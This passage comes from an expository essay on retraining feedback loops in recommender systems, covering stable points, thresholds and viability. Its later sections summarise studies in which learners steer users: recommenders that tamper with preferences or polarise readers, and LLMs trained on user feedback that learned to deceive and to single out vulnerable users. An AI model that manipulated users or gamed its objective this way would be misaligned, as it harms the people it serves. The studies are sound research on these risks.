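in which the new distribution of data, dₜ, depends on the previous distribution as well as on the deployed model. In one of their examples, a fixed share of the data adjusts to the current model in each round, and the rest stays as it was. If the share is one half and the operator keeps the same model, a quarter of the data will still reflect the earlier state after two rounds, and an eighth after three.

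Different groups may also learn about a new model at different speeds. Brown and colleagues simulated this using the credit records from the original lending experiment and three groups of applicants, each of which responded one round later than the one before. When responses were moderately strong, the fastest group received 2.37% more favourable predictions than the slowest over the first ten rounds.

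An equilibrium in this setting is a stable pair, made up of a model and a distribution. Deploying the model again leaves the distribution unchanged, and the model is optimal on that distribution. Memory makes such an equilibrium harder to reach. Suppose the next outcome is

1 + εy + εθ,

where y is the last outcome and θ is the current prediction. Retraining sets θ equal to y, so the next outcome is 1 + 2εθ. The feedback has doubled, because the last outcome now has an effect through the prediction and another through the population's memory.

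With ε = 0.6 and a first prediction of 1 that matches the last outcome, the predictions become 2.2, 3.64 and 5.37, and keep growing. Without the memory term, they would settle at 2.5. If the operator stopped retraining and kept predicting 1, the outcomes would settle at 4. The unbounded growth in this example therefore requires both retraining and memory. In general, Brown and colleagues' theorem requires ε to be below γ/(γ + L), whereas the original theorem required only that ε be below γ/L.

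After each deployment, the operator could also wait for the data to nearly settle before retraining. Brown and colleagues proved that this works under similar conditions. Waiting can reduce the number of retrainings, but the total number of rounds they proved sufficient is smaller for ordinary retraining.

They still assume that memory is temporary. When ε is below 1, any two populations that face the same model for long enough will end up with the same distribution, regardless of their histories. A permanent change of taste would violate this assumption. Farina and Perdomo allow the data to depend in any way on all the models deployed so far, as on a music platform that gradually changes what its listeners like. They call a sequence of models stable if no single model would have done better on the resulting data. This definition still applies when changes are permanent, but it does not require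 any particular ranking to last.

If the people in the loop have memory, they can store part of a pattern. If a company deleted its model and trained a new one, the old ranking might still return because viewers had acquired a taste for what the old model showed them.

### What fades without repetition?

Unlike the trail across a field or the robot's nodes, a model's parameters do not fade without use. They change only when someone retrains the model. When Pinterest tested its new model without retraining, the model's advantage in saved images shrank over two weeks. Xia and colleagues attribute this to changes in users' behaviour, to which the fixed model could not adapt.

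In the slow loop, neglect can weaken a pattern only through how the company updates the model. Training a new model on recent logs is the method most like the trail. The company discards the old parameters and ignores records older than a chosen period, as in the restaurant simulation with its four-month limit. A ranking pattern can outlast that period only if recent behaviour keeps recreating it, either because the recommender still produces it or because people would behave that way anyway.

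*Knowledge-Geometry Decoupling* (2026) describes continuing from the previous day's parameters as the standard industrial method. This method preserves more of the earlier training. According to *Inherit4Rec* (2026), the file saved from the day before also includes statistics accumulated by the training algorithm and the schedule that controls the size of its steps. Earlier training can therefore affect how the model learns from new data, as well as where it starts.

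New data may still overwrite old patterns. To limit this, Netflix mixes a sample of older data into its daily updates and periodically retrains on a long stretch of history. But its training method lowers the scores of titles that the homepage rarely shows. For each title that a viewer saw, the method adds some randomly chosen titles as negative examples, and a rarely shown title appears much more often among these than among the successes. Wang and colleagues want this effect, because a high score for an obscure title may be noise.

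ByteDance's system has an even closer counterpart to decay through disuse. It stores a separate set of learned numbers for each user or video that has appeared often enough, and deletes a set that has been inactive for a chosen period. Like the robot's habits, these sets need repetition to form and continued use to persist. However, they disappear all at once instead of weakening gradually, and Liu, Zou and colleagues introduced the deletion to save memory.

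A company may also keep all its past data and train on the whole archive. Hardt's formulas show how much difference this makes, although he derived them for language models, which predict the next word or part of a word. Each round adds some fresh, high-quality text and some text generated by the current model to the archive. The initial error is the difference between the first model's predictions and the fresh text.

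Suppose a tenth of each round's new data is fresh. If the company trains only on the latest round, each retraining multiplies the error by 0.9, so the error halves in about 7 rounds. If it keeps everything, the error after t rounds is eventually proportional to

t^(−r/(r + g)),

where r and g are the amounts of fresh and generated text added per round. Here the exponent is −0.1, so halving the error takes about a thousandfold increase in the number of elapsed rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024).

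The same formulas can separate the effect of re-enactment (the model's own output returning as training data) from the effect of storage. The table shows the share of the initial error that remains if an archive starts with ten times as much data as each round adds.

| New data in each round | Data used for training | After 10 rounds | After 100 rounds | After 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
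| All fresh | Latest round | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 90% generated by the model | Latest round | 35% | 0.003% | Almost 0% |
| All fresh | Everything | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 90% generated by the model | Everything | 94% | 79% | 63% |

Re-enactment and storage each preserve the error for a while, but together they preserve it far longer. A model trained on the whole archive generates text that matches the archive. Adding this text leaves the archive's overall pattern unchanged but makes the archive larger, so each later batch of fresh text has less influence. Without an archive, re-enactment can preserve a pattern indefinitely only if the model's output makes up all the new data. In that case, retraining reproduces whatever model the company started with.

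The same arithmetic applies to Hardt's model of watch time if the feedback strength is 0.9 and each round adds the same amount of data about every video. With squared error, the best prediction for a video is its average watch time in the training data, so an archive slows learning in the same way. The percentages then describe the remaining distance from the stable point. At that point, 90% of the predicted watch time comes from the prediction's own influence. Re-enactment determines this share, and an archive doesn't change it.

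A stored pattern can still be a habit, since the robot's nodes are also a store. But the nodes lose weight unless the robot keeps returning to them, whereas old records in an archive lose influence only as different data outnumber them. Pinterest's ranking model, which the company retrains from scratch, is therefore closer to the robot than a recommender trained on its complete history is. But one of the model's inputs summarises each user's long-term behaviour, so some old patterns can survive there without being repeated.

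## Do stable points have viability conditions?

Barandiaran and Egbert's model cell recovers from a small loss of its chemical A but dies after a large one, even if its food level never changes. A stable model would have viability conditions in a similar sense if retraining could restore it after some disturbances but not others. Whether this is so depends on how the data respond to the model. Hardt's *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, from July 2026, deals mainly with responses proportional to the prediction. When this kind of feedback is weak enough for retraining to settle, retraining can restore the stable model after any disturbance.

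### A weak signal in a strong loop

In Hardt's model, a video's average watch time is the stable signal, αf*, plus the predicted watch time multiplied by the feedback strength β. Here f* is the video's quality and α is the weight it carries. With squared error, retraining therefore gives

next prediction = αf* + β × last prediction.

Retraining returns the same prediction when that prediction equals αf*/(1 − β).

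Suppose a video's quality is 20 seconds, α is 0.1 and β is 0.9. The stable point is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 seconds, which equals the video's quality. If the first model wrongly predicts 60 seconds, the video gets a prominent position and people watch it for 2 + 54 = 56 seconds on average. The next models predict 56, 52.4 and about 49.2 seconds. Each round leaves 90% of the previous error, so after 22 rounds less than a tenth of the original error remains and the prediction is about 23.9 seconds.

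Quality directly supplies only 2 of the 20 seconds at the stable point, but it determines where the predictions settle because it adds two seconds in every round, while the first model's error enters the loop once and then fades. The contributions from all rounds add up to 2 + 1.8 + 1.62 + … = 20.

The feedback magnifies this signal. If viewers suddenly stopped responding to prominence, the next retraining would cut the first video's prediction from 20 seconds to 2 and a second video's from 10 seconds to 1. The first video would still rank above the second, so the feedback accounts for most of the size of the predictions but not for their order.

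The ranking can depend on the feedback if some videos respond to promotion more than others. Suppose video A has a signal of 2 seconds and a feedback strength of 0.5, while video B has a signal of 1 second and a feedback strength of 0.9. Retraining settles on 4 seconds for A and 10 for B. B leads only because promotion affects it more, and A would overtake it if the feedback stopped. Because the loop helps to sustain this ranking, the ranking is a better candidate for a self-sustaining pattern than a ranking by quality.

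Even this ranking has no point of no return, because retraining brings the two videos' predictions to 4 and 10 seconds wherever they start. A temporary loss of the signal would not change the long-run result either. In the example with a quality of 20 seconds, 50 rounds without a signal would reduce the prediction to about 0.1 seconds. Once the signal returned, the prediction would climb nine tenths of the way back in 22 rounds.

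Hardt extends this result to signals and feedback that change over time. If the feedback strength always stays below a fixed limit that is less than 1, any two starting models become increasingly alike, even if the environment never settles. If the environment repeats a yearly cycle, the models settle into a yearly cycle too.

### How operators can control strong feedback

When β is greater than 1, the predictions can keep growing without limit. Suppose β is 1.5, α is still 0.1, and two videos have qualities of 20 and 10 seconds. The first model predicts 10 and 30, which is the wrong order. The next predictions are 17 and 46, then 27.5 and 70. Both keep growing, and the worse video stays ahead forever. The loop still has a stable point, at predictions of −4 and −2 seconds, but these are impossible as watch times and also in the wrong order.

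Hardt considers two remedies. The first is regularisation, which here adds a penalty of δ times the squared prediction to the loss. Machine-learning engineers normally use such penalties to stop a model from fitting chance patterns in its training data. In this model, the penalty divides each new prediction by 1 + δ, and retraining converges if β lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ.

With δ = 3, each round leaves 37.5% of the error, and the predictions for the two videos settle at 0.8 and 0.4 seconds. People then watch the videos for 3.2 and 1.6 seconds. The predictions are a quarter of the true watch times, but they put the videos in the right order.

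The second remedy, normalisation, rescales all the predictions to a fixed overall size after each retraining. For two videos, the predictions can be drawn as an arrow on graph paper, with the first prediction measured across and the second up. The arrow's length represents the overall size of the predictions, and its direction represents their ratio. Normalisation resets the length every time, so only the direction can change.

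Let φ be the angle between the model's arrow and the signal's, and let f* also have a length of 1. Hardt proved that each round reduces tan(φ/2) to at most

β/(α + β)

of its previous value. With α = 0.1 and β = 0.9, a model that starts at a right angle to the signal comes within about 11° of it in 22 rounds. If β is 9.9, the same guarantee takes about 230 rounds. The result holds for any positive feedback, however strong, unless the first model points in exactly the opposite direction to the signal.

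Both remedies preserve the ranking by quality but not the true scale of the watch times. This matters little if a company needs only a ranking, but one that needs accurate forecasts, for instance to sell advertising time, would have to correct the scale afterwards.

### The loop without a signal

Taking away the signal shows what the loop can sustain by itself. If α is 0, each prediction is simply β times the last one, and there are three cases for positive feedback:

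- **If β is below 1, the pattern dies out.** With β = 0.9, a prediction of 60 seconds falls to about 6 in 22 rounds.
- **If β is exactly 1, every model is a fixed point.** A prediction of 60 seconds stays at 60, but if a fault in the data changes it to 57, it stays at 57.
- **If β is above 1, the predictions grow without limit,** except for a prediction of exactly 0.

In the middle case, the loop perfectly reproduces whatever model it starts with. This makes it look the most like a self-sustaining pattern, but the loop doesn't restore a model that has been changed. With real data, each round's training sample adds a small random error that later rounds never correct. If these errors are independent and typically about one second, the prediction will typically be about ten seconds from its starting value after 100 rounds.

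With normalisation, every positive β behaves like the middle case. Without a signal, rescaling undoes any growth or shrinkage, and each model has the same direction as the one before. The loop then preserves whatever ranking it starts with, but does not restore that ranking after a disturbance.

So if the response is proportional to the prediction, the loop alone doesn't hold any particular pattern in place. A curved response might, although some curved responses lead to the same equation. For example, the chance that a viewer clicks on a video can't go above 100%, so it can't keep rising in proportion to a score. But Hardt shows that if the signal and the feedback add up on the log-odds scale (the logarithm of the chance of a click divided by the chance of no click), training with the usual loss for clicks gives the same proportional rule for the predicted log-odds. A threshold can exist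 only if the rule for getting from one model to the next is itself curved.

### An invented example with a threshold

Consider an invented service that gives cooking clips more prominence when it predicts that people will watch them for longer. Its model has one parameter, θ, which is the predicted number of minutes per visit. After deployment, the average viewing time is

aθ²/(1 + θ²).

When the prediction is low, the service places the clips where hardly anyone finds them. When it is high, viewing time approaches a ceiling, a, because people have limited time. Nobody watches the clips when θ is 0, so there is no stable signal. The formula is a simple illustration and does not describe any real service. Anagnostides and colleagues use the same kind of construction in their proofs, with a quadratic loss that makes the retrained model equal to any response function they choose.

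With squared error, the next θ is the average viewing time under the previous θ. If a is 2.5, there are three stable points: 0, 0.5 and 2. Retraining from 0.6 gives 0.66, 0.76 and 0.92, and the sequence continues up to 2. Retraining from 0.4 gives 0.34, 0.27 and 0.16, and the sequence continues down to 0. So 0 and 2 are attracting, and 0.5 is a threshold between them.

At θ = 2, the model's influence produces all of the viewing time. Unlike the proportional loop without a signal, this one restores a particular value after a small disturbance. If a faulty batch of data reduces θ from 2 to 1.5, retraining brings it back to 2, but if the batch reduces θ to 0.4, the pattern is lost.

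The upper stable point also depends on the ceiling, a. A positive stable point must satisfy θ² − aθ + 1 = 0, which has real solutions only if a is at least 2. As a falls to 2, the upper stable point and the threshold meet at θ = 1. Below a = 2, the only stable point is 0. The living state of the model cell disappears in much the same way.

Suppose a rival service takes some of the viewers' time, lowering a from 2.5 to 1.8 while θ is 2. The predictions then fall each round. The last column of the table shows the value that a would have to rise to, and stay at, to save the pattern.

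| Retrainings at a = 1.8 | θ | To save the pattern, a must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| 4 | 0.96 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 0.77 | 2.07 |
| 8 | 0.56 | 2.35 |
| 9 | 0.43 | 2.76 |
| 10 | 0.28 | 3.85 |
| 11 | 0.13 | 7.77 |

If the environment recovers after eight retrainings, with a returning to 2.5, θ is still above 0.5 and climbs to about 1.97 over the next ten rounds, so the pattern survives. If the same recovery comes one retraining later, θ is already too low and continues down to 0.

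### Matching the cell's regions

Barandiaran and Egbert give general versions of their definitions that others might apply to other models. Their viability space combines a system's internal variables with the external conditions it needs, here θ and a.

- The viable region contains the combinations in which the high pattern will last if a stays the same. For a = 2.5, this means any θ above 0.5.
- The precarious region contains those in which the pattern will disappear unless a rises. At a = 1.8, θ = 2 is precarious, although it was viable before a fell.
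- The terminal region contains those in which no possible rise in a would be enough. If a can never exceed 2.5, the pattern becomes terminal when θ falls below 0.5, between the eighth and ninth retrainings.
- The dead region is θ = 0, where the clips get no viewing time however high a is.

The last column of the table plays the role of the cell's normative field. The requirement rises slowly at first and then very quickly.

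The terminal region depends on how a can change. If viewers' free time could raise the ceiling to 3, the pattern would still be precarious after nine retrainings and become terminal at the tenth.

A pattern can also leave the viable region long before anyone notices. If a falls only to 1.99, the upper stable point no longer exists, but the predictions take around 60 retrainings to collapse because they change very slowly near θ = 1. With weekly retraining, the collapse would take more than a year. For most of that time, restoring a to 2.5 would save the pattern.

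Adding even a weak signal can prevent a permanent collapse. Suppose enthusiasts search for cooking clips no matter where the service places the clips, which adds 0.11 minutes to the average viewing time. At a = 2.5, the only stable point is then about 2.17, and retraining reaches it even from 0. If a falls to 1.8, the prediction settles at about 1.1 instead of collapsing, and it returns to 2.17 when a returns to 2.5. At that point, the signal supplies only about 5% of the viewing time.

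### Why convergence guarantees exclude thresholds

Perdomo and colleagues proved that when feedback is weak enough, there is a single stable point, and retraining reaches it from any starting point. Feedback that weak therefore can't produce a threshold like the one at 0.5, which separates two other stable points.

For the cooking clips, the theorem's quantity ρ is the steepest slope of the response curve, which is about 0.65a. The theorem applies only when a is below about 1.54. A threshold exists only when a is above 2, where the steepest slope is at least 1.3. Between 1.54 and 2, the theorem does not guarantee convergence, but retraining still converges to 0 from every starting point.

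Strong feedback is therefore necessary for a threshold but does not guarantee one. The price forecast described earlier has strong feedback but no threshold, because it has only one stable point.

The guarantee of convergence also depends on which models the operator allows. Suppose a is 2.5 and the company permits only predictions of at least 1.25 minutes. Over this range the steepest slope is about 0.95, so the theorem guarantees convergence to 2. The company's rule would also keep the pattern from collapsing if a fell to 1.8, because predictions would stop falling at 1.25 and would return to 2 after a returned to 2.5.

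If a real loop satisfied the theorem's condition throughout, its stable model would have no viability limits of this kind. A change in the environment might move the stable point, but restoring the environment would always eventually restore the old model. Farina and Perdomo call the assumption of weak, smoothly varying influence "patently false in practice". The loops that organisations run could therefore have thresholds, although the failure of the assumption is not evidence that they do.

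Anagnostides and colleagues proved that when ρ is even slightly above 1, the number of retraining results needed to find one approximately stable model can grow exponentially with the number of parameters. So an operator of a large model could not expect to find every stable point and map the boundaries between them by trial and error.

### Can an operator tell a signal from a loop?

Hardt gives a method for estimating the feedback strength from three successive models. In the first example, the predictions were 60, 56 and 52.4 seconds. The changes are −4 and −3.6, so β = (−3.6)/(−4) = 0.9. The signal is 56 − 0.9 × 60 = 2 seconds, and the stable point is 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20 seconds. An operator could deploy that prediction immediately instead of waiting for dozens of rounds.

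The method assumes a proportional response, so it gives a misleading answer for the cooking clips. If the model starts at 1.9, the next two predictions are about 1.958 and 1.983. The formula then gives a feedback strength of 0.43, a stable signal of 1.14 minutes and a stable point of 2.00. The stable point is right, but an operator who believed the signal estimate would expect people to watch 1.14 minutes of cooking clips without any promotion, when they would watch none.

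The mistake arises because any smooth curve looks nearly straight close to a stable point, so the operator can't tell from small movements around that point whether quality or the model's own influence holds a pattern in place. The operator would have to look further away, for example by deploying a model with a very low prediction or by breaking the link between predictions and positions.

Researchers have very little data of this kind. Kehrenberg and colleagues know of no work that has recorded a distribution map by deploying a series of models in the real world. Such a record would cover only the models someone had tried, and collecting it could be very expensive or even unethical. Nobody can yet say whether a particular commercial system has a threshold, or how close the system is to it.

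The online music market offers some indirect evidence. After researchers inverted its chart, the songs they had wrongly promoted began to lose their lead. A single stable order, based largely on quality, would explain this better than two self-sustaining charts separated by a threshold. However, participants could still find every song on the page, whereas the service in the cooking example hides clips with low predictions.

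### Thresholds in other models of recommenders

Researchers have found thresholds in models that include more of a recommender's environment. In *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users*, Lankireddy, Nair and Manjunath (2024) study a system that assumes each person's tastes are fixed, although each item it shows pulls them slightly towards that item. The system usually shows the items it estimates the person likes best but sometimes shows others. A parameter, called c here, controls how strongly it favours the apparent favourites.

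The simplest case has just two items, at +1 and −1 on a scale of taste. A person's preference, y, settles where it matches the average position of the items shown, and the model's equation becomes

y = tanh(cy).

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that stays between −1 and 1. If c is at most 1, the only solution is 0, an even mixture of the two items. If c is 2, there are also solutions at about 0.96 and −0.96, and 0 becomes a threshold between them. Someone who begins with a slight preference for either item will tend to end up with a strong preference for it. The recommender's estimate then matches a taste that its own recommendations helped to produce.

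This threshold separates two patterns, but neither has a clear point beyond which it can't recover. Suppose a person has settled at a preference of 0.96 and the company reduces c to 0.5 for a while. The preference fades towards 0 but stays positive, so raising c to 2 again would restore it to 0.96. The person would switch to the other item only if chance or some other influence pushed the preference below 0 in the meantime.

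*Stay or Stray* (Shashidhar, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) models a recommender whose users can disappear as a group. A mainstream group and a niche group have different tastes, and the recommender has to infer each visitor's group from their features. Each group visits more or less often depending on how good its recommendations are. The recommender learns quickly and the groups change their habits slowly, so whichever group visits more also has more influence on the next recommendations.

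Shashidhar and colleagues derived a critical share for the mainstream group, above which the niche group starts to leave and, under a further condition, eventually disappears. In one simulated setup, the critical share was 35% of users. The niche group left when the mainstream group made up half of the users, but both groups stayed when it made up a quarter. In this model, a group's visits change at a rate proportional to how often it already visits, so a group that has stopped visiting completely can't return, just as a cell with no A can't regain it.

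The critical share can also change. In another simulation, the mainstream group made up 50% of users and the critical share was initially 53%, so both groups began to visit more often. But the extra visits changed what the recommender learned, and the critical share fell to 49%. The niche group's visits then declined, and the group eventually left. An operator who checked only the initial trend would have expected both groups to stay.

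Shashidhar and colleagues also studied about 410 million interactions on a commercial music service. They counted listeners as having stopped using the service after 30 consecutive days without activity. Close to half of the listeners who mostly chose niche music stopped, compared with about a quarter of those who mostly chose popular music. When the researchers fitted their model to these data and simulated it, all the niche listeners left. The records are consistent with the theory but do not show a real threshold, because niche listeners may have had other reasons to leave and the group disappeared completely only in the simulation.

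### Is a threshold enough?

A stable point needs more than a threshold to have viability conditions. Otherwise, the "on" position of a light switch would have them. If someone pushes the lever less than halfway, a spring returns it to where it was, and if they push it further, the spring carries it to the other side. The "on" position therefore survives small disturbances but not large ones, and it also depends on conditions such as an intact spring.

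One reason to treat the cell differently is that its threshold comes from how the cell maintains itself. The amount of A matters because A helps make more A while also breaking down, whereas the lever's position does nothing to make or repair the spring. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore describe the loss of viability as the point at which breakdown overwhelms self-maintenance, which can happen well before anything physically falls apart.

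By this standard, the cooking clips are closer to the cell than to the switch. The change in θ from one retraining to the next is

aθ²/(1 + θ²) − θ.

The first term is the viewing time that the current prediction brings in, and the second is the old prediction, which retraining discards. The high pattern lasts only while the first term makes up for the second, unlike a light switch, which stays on without anything being replaced. If the service stopped giving the clips any prominence but kept retraining on the results, θ would fall to 0 in one round.

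But the comparison fails because the two systems lose different things. When the cell reaches A = 0, the reactions that made it a cell have stopped, whereas when θ reaches 0, the service still has a working model that it can keep retraining. The model correctly predicts that nobody will watch cooking clips. Only the high prediction is gone, and calling this "death" requires a reason for treating that prediction's survival as what matters.

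The equations give no reason to single out one pattern as the living one. At a = 2.5, θ = 0 and θ = 2 are both stable, attract nearby models, and predict the average viewing time exactly. One could just as well treat the low pattern as the living one and say that it dies when θ rises above 0.5. The same is true of the person whose taste can settle on either of two items, since either preference ends if the other replaces it. A threshold shows what would end a pattern, but every rival pattern has the same kind of limit.

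Barandiaran and Egbert avoid this symmetry by starting from a system whose activity makes it a distinct individual, then asking which conditions it needs. However, the single reaction in their own model may be too simple to count as such an individual. This problem is worse for a retraining loop with a threshold, because the mathematics of its two stable points does not identify an individual that survives at one and dies at the other.

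## Does anything in the loop act to keep the pattern going?

A bacterium that runs short of sugar can swim to where there is more. Enactivists similarly require an agent to regulate its interactions with its surroundings in a way that helps it stay viable; persisting is not enough. In the invented service with the cooking clips, the pattern collapsed if the prediction fell below a threshold, but nothing in the service reacted when the prediction came close to it.

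Plain retraining can't react to a threat to the pattern, because each round only finds the model that best fits the current data. It doesn't compare the data that different models would produce. Other learning methods do, directly or indirectly, and some of them end up changing people's behaviour to improve their own scores. Such a method changes its surroundings, but it may not do so to preserve any pattern.

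### The slope that retraining ignores

The split of performative risk into learning and steering applies to its slope as well. Let L(θ, φ) be the average loss of model θ on the data that arise under model φ. The performative risk of θ is then L(θ, θ), and its slope is the sum of two parts:

- the slope when the predictions change and the data stay fixed;
- the slope when the data change and the predictions stay fixed.

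For a model with many parameters, the gradient is the list of slopes, one for each parameter. Izzo, Ying and Zou (2021), in *How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model*, split the gradient in this way and point out that earlier methods follow only the first part. Retraining stops at a stable point because the first part is zero there, even if the second part is not.

In the biased coin example, with both the fixed bias and the feedback strength at 0.2,

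L(θ, φ) = ¼ − 2θ(0.2 + 0.2φ) + θ².

The first part of the slope is therefore 1.6θ − 0.4 and the second is −0.4θ.

| θ | Part that retraining follows | Part from moving the data | Total slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (stable) | 0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| 0.30 | 0.08 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 0.333 (optimal) | 0.133 | −0.133 | 0 |

At the stable point the total slope is negative, so a larger θ would lower the loss. Suppose a learner changes θ in each round by half the total slope, in the direction that lowers the loss. Starting from 0.25, θ moves to 0.3, 0.32 and 0.328, and approaches 0.333. If the learner used half of the first part only, its rule would be the retraining rule and θ would stay at 0.25. The move away from 0.25 is therefore due entirely to the second part, which leads the learner to exaggerate the coin's bias.

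Data from a single deployment aren't enough to estimate the second part, so Izzo and colleagues' algorithm, performative gradient descent, compares deployments. If θ goes from 0.20 to 0.24 and the chance of heads after a +1 marker goes from 74% to 74.8%, then that chance rises by 0.2 per unit of θ. The algorithm starts with some rounds of ordinary gradient descent to collect such comparisons, then follows both parts. Users must know the general form of the data, for example a mixture of bell curves whose centres move with the model. They also need at least as many past deployments as the model has parameters, which rules out large recommenders.

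Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe another approach: record every prediction with its outcome, and use the prediction as an extra input when learning to predict outcomes. This can show how outcomes respond to predictions if the operator randomised the predictions suitably. It can fail with a smooth model and no randomness, because the features then determine the prediction and nobody can separate their effects from the prediction's. An ordinary log may therefore lack the information a learner needs to steer outcomes.

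Steering can also make learning harder. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) proved a trade-off between changing the world through predictions and learning from it. In their worst case, the people in the sample fulfil the predictions while the wider population defies them. For example, an app's existing users might do what it predicts, giving its developers a false picture of everyone else.

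### Steering that nobody asked for

Performative gradient descent steers the data because its designers built in an estimate of how the data respond. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked whether a learner might start to steer without being designed to. An incentive to change the data exists whenever doing so would improve the learner's performance. They call the incentive hidden if the training method would not lead even a very capable learner to act on it, and revealed if it would.

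In the first of two small tests, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so the best predictions for the current round are zero. But if the prediction for one of the numbers is above 0.5, the other number doesn't vary in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, a prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the expected squared error in the current round and lowers it by 1 in the next round. Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this.

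The second test is a prisoner's dilemma in which the learner plays against its own previous move. Defecting earns half a point more than cooperating in the current round but lowers the next round's reward by one point. Constant defection therefore loses half a point per round, while constant cooperation scores zero. The learner was set to maximise only its current reward, so the intended behaviour was to defect, and a basic learner almost always did.

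Adding population-based training changed the results. This method trains many learners side by side, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly varies their settings. Large populations often failed both tests, even though no learner had to plan ahead. A learner that cooperated in one round faced better conditions in the next, so it scored well and the procedure copied it.

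Krueger and colleagues also found failures without this selection. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from experience, was meant to optimize only the current reward, but in three of five runs it kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. It tended to repeat its moves, so cooperation usually followed cooperation, and the algorithm credited the current move with rewards that the previous one had produced.

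The proposed remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment so that each one's effects benefit another. In both tests, this reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the basic learner's level. It would also work on the coin. If two forecasters each influenced the other's coin instead of their own, even a forecaster that followed the full slope of its own loss would settle at 0.25, because exaggerating would no longer make its own coin easier to predict.

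Krueger and colleagues then simulated a news recommender 20 times with population-based training and 20 times without. Showing an article increased a reader's interest in its topic and affected how likely that type of reader was to return. With population-based training, the recommender became accurate sooner, but the readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Among recommenders of equal accuracy, the extra change appeared only above 60% accuracy. Context swapping did not work well in this simulation. The simulation assumed that articles influence readers, so the results are evidence about training methods, not about how easily real readers change.

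Many companies that use plain retraining also test several models on live traffic and keep the one with the best results. That selection is an outer loop much like population-based training. If each model serves the same users long enough for changing them to improve its results, the company could select models that steer users, even though it trained each one only to fit current data.

### Recommenders that change their users

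Reinforcement learning trains a system to maximize its total reward over a series of actions, so the system can account for delayed effects on users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) compared a recommender trained this way with a short-sighted one that considered only the next choice. Their simulated users' tastes can be drawn as directions on a circle, all starting near 130°. The users gradually adopted tastes that they expected the recommender to satisfy. Users whose tastes were near either of two points on the circle chose more consistently, which made them easier to serve.

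The researchers scored users' choices in three ways: by their tastes at the time, by their initial tastes, and by the tastes they would have developed if the recommendations had been random.

| Recommender | Current tastes | Initial tastes | Tastes under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Reinforcement learning | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Reinforcement learning scored on all three | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

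The recommender trained with reinforcement learning got the most engagement by drawing users towards one region of the circle. Judged by their original tastes, the content they ended up choosing had no value to them. The short-sighted recommender also moved tastes in that direction, though less far, so a change in users' tastes doesn't by itself show that a system has learned to exploit its influence.

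Carroll and colleagues chose a setting in which reinforcement learning would act on its incentive, and say real settings may differ. They noted in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulative influence on preferences occurs in practice.

Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, trained a Q-learning system to recommend 30 political articles in a row, choosing each from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source. In their simulation, seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own. With left-wing users, the system learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the session finding out their leaning, the second quarter showing them mainly right-wing articles, and the rest showing them mainly left-wing ones. It swapped the order of the two sources for right-wing users and showed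 centrists what they liked.

The second stage gives up some clicks at first to gain more later. One simulated user clicks on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of right-wing ones. Suppose seven right-wing articles would raise the user's click rate on left-wing articles to 75%, the highest the simulation allows. Showing those seven instead of left-wing articles would lose about 2.1 clicks, but the 15 left-wing articles that follow would get about 5.3 more clicks than they would have at the 40% rate.

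A much cruder policy earned similar rewards by recommending ten articles at random and then staying with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that the system could have done about as well without tampering, yet it learned to tamper in every training run. However, about a third of the ten random articles would come from the opposing side, so the crude policy may have earned some of its reward by accidentally polarising people.

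The formal definition of user tampering compares the trained system with what the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on preferences. If the two would ever make different recommendations, the system exploits user tampering. This test is broad, and a similar one would flag plain retraining, which gives 0.25 on the biased coin with feedback and 0.2 without it, even though retraining never follows the part of the slope that comes from moving the data. Context swapping better distinguishes plain retraining from the steering learner, because it leaves plain retraining at 0.25 but lowers the steering learner from 0.333.

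Later work studies systems other than recommenders. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formalizes cases where an AI system can change what people want, so that the same event may be good by a person's old preferences and bad by the new ones. It compares eight definitions of alignment and concludes that each may either allow undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, used reinforcement learning to train language models on feedback from simulated users. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive. Even when only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the models learned to identify them and behaved appropriately with the rest.

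*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (Mollabagher and Naghizadeh, 2025) also models users who resist, sometimes deliberately ignoring recommendations to limit how much their preferences change. This behaviour resembles adaptivity, the enactive term for detecting and countering a dangerous tendency, more closely than anything plain retraining does. But these users are protecting their own tastes, which may work against keeping the recommender's ranking in place.

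### What does the steering serve?

A learner that steers its data to lower its loss will help keep a pattern going only if the pattern makes the data easier to predict. Kehrenberg and colleagues describe the aim of performative prediction as finding models that work well on the data those models induce. This aim does not require any particular pattern to survive.

In the cooking example, when the service's viewing-time ceiling is 2.5, retraining has stable points at 0, 0.5 and 2 minutes. With squared error, the performative risk is the variance of viewing times plus the squared gap between the prediction and the average viewing time it produces. That gap is zero at every stable point. If the variance is the same whatever the prediction, all three points therefore have the same performative risk, including 2, where the pattern flourishes, and 0, where it disappears.

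The variation is unlikely to be constant, though. When nobody watches, every viewing time is exactly zero and a prediction of zero is never wrong. When people watch for two minutes on average, some will watch longer than others, so the model will make errors. On this more realistic assumption, a learner that knew the whole response curve could get a perfect score by hiding the cooking clips so that nobody watches them.

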